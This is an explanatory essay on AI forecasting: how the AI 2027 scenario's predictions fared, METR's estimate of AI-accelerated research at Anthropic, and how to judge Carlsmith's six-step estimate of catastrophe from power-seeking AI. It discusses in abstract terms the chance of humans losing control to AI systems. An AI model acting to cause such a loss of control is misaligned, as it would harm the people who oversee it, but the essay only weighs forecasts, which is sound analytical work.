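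The AI Futures Project, which wrote the AI 2027 scenario, checked its own forecasts in *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions* (February 2026) and estimated that progress had been about 65% as fast as predicted. The scenario predicted that AI would score 85% on a standard coding test by mid-2025, but the best score was 74.5%. OpenAI's revenue, though, slightly exceeded the prediction.

By August, the AI Futures Project put the pace of progress at 70 to 90% of the scenario's. The scenario had predicted that China would merge its AI projects, but China had not done so. Three extrapolations, from time horizons, revenue and the speedup AI gave programmers, produced similar dates for the automation of coding. Daniel Kokotajlo took this agreement as a reason for somewhat more confidence, although the same few people had chosen the inputs for all three.

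Three months later, in *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), METR estimated that Anthropic was improving its models about twice as fast as before, and tentatively attributed about 80% of the acceleration to AI's help with research. In *Q3.5 Timelines Update*, Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026) calculated that AI alone was making progress 1.7 times as fast, which put events five months ahead of the AI 2027 scenario. In August, even their most aggressive model had given this less than a 4% chance. Unless companies deliberately slow down, they now expect that AI will be able to replace a company's human researchers in 2027.

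This update also has weak inputs. Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR found most informative, and much of that evidence had several plausible interpretations. *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (Lorica, 2026) reports that the estimated acceleration ranges from 1.1 to 2.9 times depending on how METR analysed the benchmarks, and falls to 1.4 when models from other companies are included. If AI caused 80% of the extra speed, a simple calculation puts its contribution at 1.8 times for METR's central estimate and 1.32 times for the lower figure of 1.4.

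Tadepalli (2026), in *I don't expect superintelligence in 2027*, argues that Anthropic has probably also increased the computing power it uses for experiments, which would explain part of the acceleration. In informal polls, Anthropic's staff reported that AI made their own work up to 12 times as fast. Tadepalli calculates that even a sevenfold speedup would mean Anthropic should prefer losing 98% of its researchers to losing its best AI models. OpenAI asked its own researchers about roughly this trade-off, and the typical answer implied a speedup of only about 1.3 times.

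Tadepalli adds that METR's evidence concerns AI research and does not show that AI able to automate that research would soon surpass experts in every other field. The boldest claims in the AI 2027 scenario are about 2027, so nobody can check them yet.

Other forecasters were surprised too. In *Recent AI progress wasn’t overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*, Todd (2026) compared forecasts with 18 months of results and found that most had underestimated the pace of progress. In a December 2024 survey of more than 1,000 AI researchers, the median estimate for when AI would solve a major open problem in mathematics, such as a Millennium Prize problem, was about 2054. Todd reports that AI seems to have solved a Millennium Prize problem in September 2026, although the result was still awaiting formal validation in October. The computer-checked proof of the Riemann hypothesis, another Millennium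 Prize problem, followed in November. Todd ranks AI 2027 among the most accurate forecasts.

### Why an uninformative estimate is not a low one

Suppose a surveyor says that a bridge has a 5% chance of collapsing this year, then admits to never having visited it. The admission makes the 5% figure worthless, but it doesn't show that the bridge is safe. Anyone who wants to call the bridge safe or to close it still needs an inspection.

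In the same way, if Carlsmith's inputs are bad, the true risk could be lower or higher than 5%. A sceptic who is confident that it is below 0.1% also has to supply inputs. If they accept all of Carlsmith's except the fifth, they must cut that one from 40% to less than 0.8%, which means being over 99% sure that people would keep or regain control after AI systems had done a trillion dollars of damage. They could instead lower all six inputs to about 32%, but then they would need a reason for each. They would still have to rule out routes to catastrophe that the six steps leave out.

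A confident high estimate is just as demanding. To reach 90% by this method, the six inputs would have to average more than 98%.

Doubt about the inputs should usually pull extreme estimates towards the middle. If someone thinks an argument for a risk of 0.1% and an argument for a risk of 10% are equally likely to be right, their overall estimate should be about 5%. If the two arguments are for 10% and 99%, it should be about 55%.

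Sceptics have a better argument, which Carlsmith partly accepts. Detailed visions of the distant future usually turn out to be wrong, often in ways that nobody discussed at the time. That record is a good reason to give any one scenario a low probability, but it would apply even if Carlsmith had chosen every input with great care. It also counts less against the broader claim that AI will cause a catastrophe in some way. Other reasons for expecting low risk, such as those Grace and Kraus give, do not depend on the quality of anyone's inputs either.

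The AI 2027 dispute shows that we can learn only a little about the truth from finding a mistake in a forecast. The bug made the forecast too early, but anyone who concluded from it that AI would progress slowly would probably have made the same mistake as most of the forecasters in Todd's comparison.

### Whether rough numbers do more good than harm

Carlsmith gave numbers mainly because phrases such as "significant risk" make disagreements hard to find. Suppose two people both put the overall risk at 2%. One thinks safe systems will be easy to build, while the other thinks they will be hard to build but that governments will contain any failure. They would disagree about what to do, since only the second would put most of the effort into helping governments respond. Readers could see this disagreement if each person gave six numbers, but not if each gave a single number or the word "low".

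The AI 2027 forecasters add that people cannot avoid forecasting. Someone deciding whether to spend years at law school has to assume something about how soon AI might do a lawyer's work. In their reply to titotal, the forecasters say that ignoring the question amounts to assuming such AI is far away, and that a flawed model combined with intuition is better than intuition alone.

titotal objected most strongly to people basing life decisions on "shoddy toy models". In titotal's view, a model should have strong theoretical support or a good fit with existing data before anyone relies on it that way. The AI 2027 model came with code, simulations and impressive graphs, which could make its guesses look like measurements. A simulation can draw its inputs from chosen ranges thousands of times and produce a smooth curve, but more runs will not correct the ranges. This is "garbage in, gospel out"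 with forecasts as the output.

*The practical value of flawed models* praises titotal's technical work but finds the philosophical conclusions overconfident. titotal's objection is strongest against a number that people repeat without its inputs. Carlsmith's 5% on its own suggests far more precision than he claimed, but presenting it with the six steps and the range from 1% to 40% gives critics something specific to dispute.

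### How to check an estimate

A reader can begin by changing one input at a time. If Carlsmith's third input rises from 40% to 50%, the result rises from 5.1% to 6.4%, but raising the last from 95% to 100% only takes it to 5.4%. Arguing about how hard it is to build safe systems is therefore more useful than arguing about whether losing power would be a catastrophe. Changing the formula is also worthwhile, since the shape of the curve mattered so much in the AI 2027 model.

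The next step is to check where each input came from. Carlsmith based his first input partly on colleagues' research into AI timelines, but wrote of the last, "I haven't thought about this one very much". It also matters whether forecasters saw the results before they settled on the inputs. The AI Futures Project said that its members had tried not to look, with one exception, but might still have been unconsciously biased towards their existing views.

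A forecaster's record helps readers judge an estimate if it covers the same subject. According to Todd, superforecasters, who have the best record on geopolitical events, underestimated AI progress more than AI experts did. Company leaders were slightly too optimistic, and what they expected within six months tended to take six to 18 months. Readers can also look for records kept by someone other than the forecasters. *AI 2027 Tracker*, an independent project, lists the evidence for and against each prediction in the AI 2027 scenario, and what would change its verdict.

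Nobody can have a record of correctly predicting human extinction, and being right about revenue or test scores is only weak evidence of good judgement about catastrophe. But some of the steps towards a catastrophe would be visible earlier. Carlsmith expected a good number of smaller failures before any that cost a trillion dollars, and gave the fourth step a 35% chance of being false, partly because people might respond to those smaller failures in time. Someone who gives a much higher or lower figure should be able to say which failures they expect in the next few years and how they expect companies and governments to respond.
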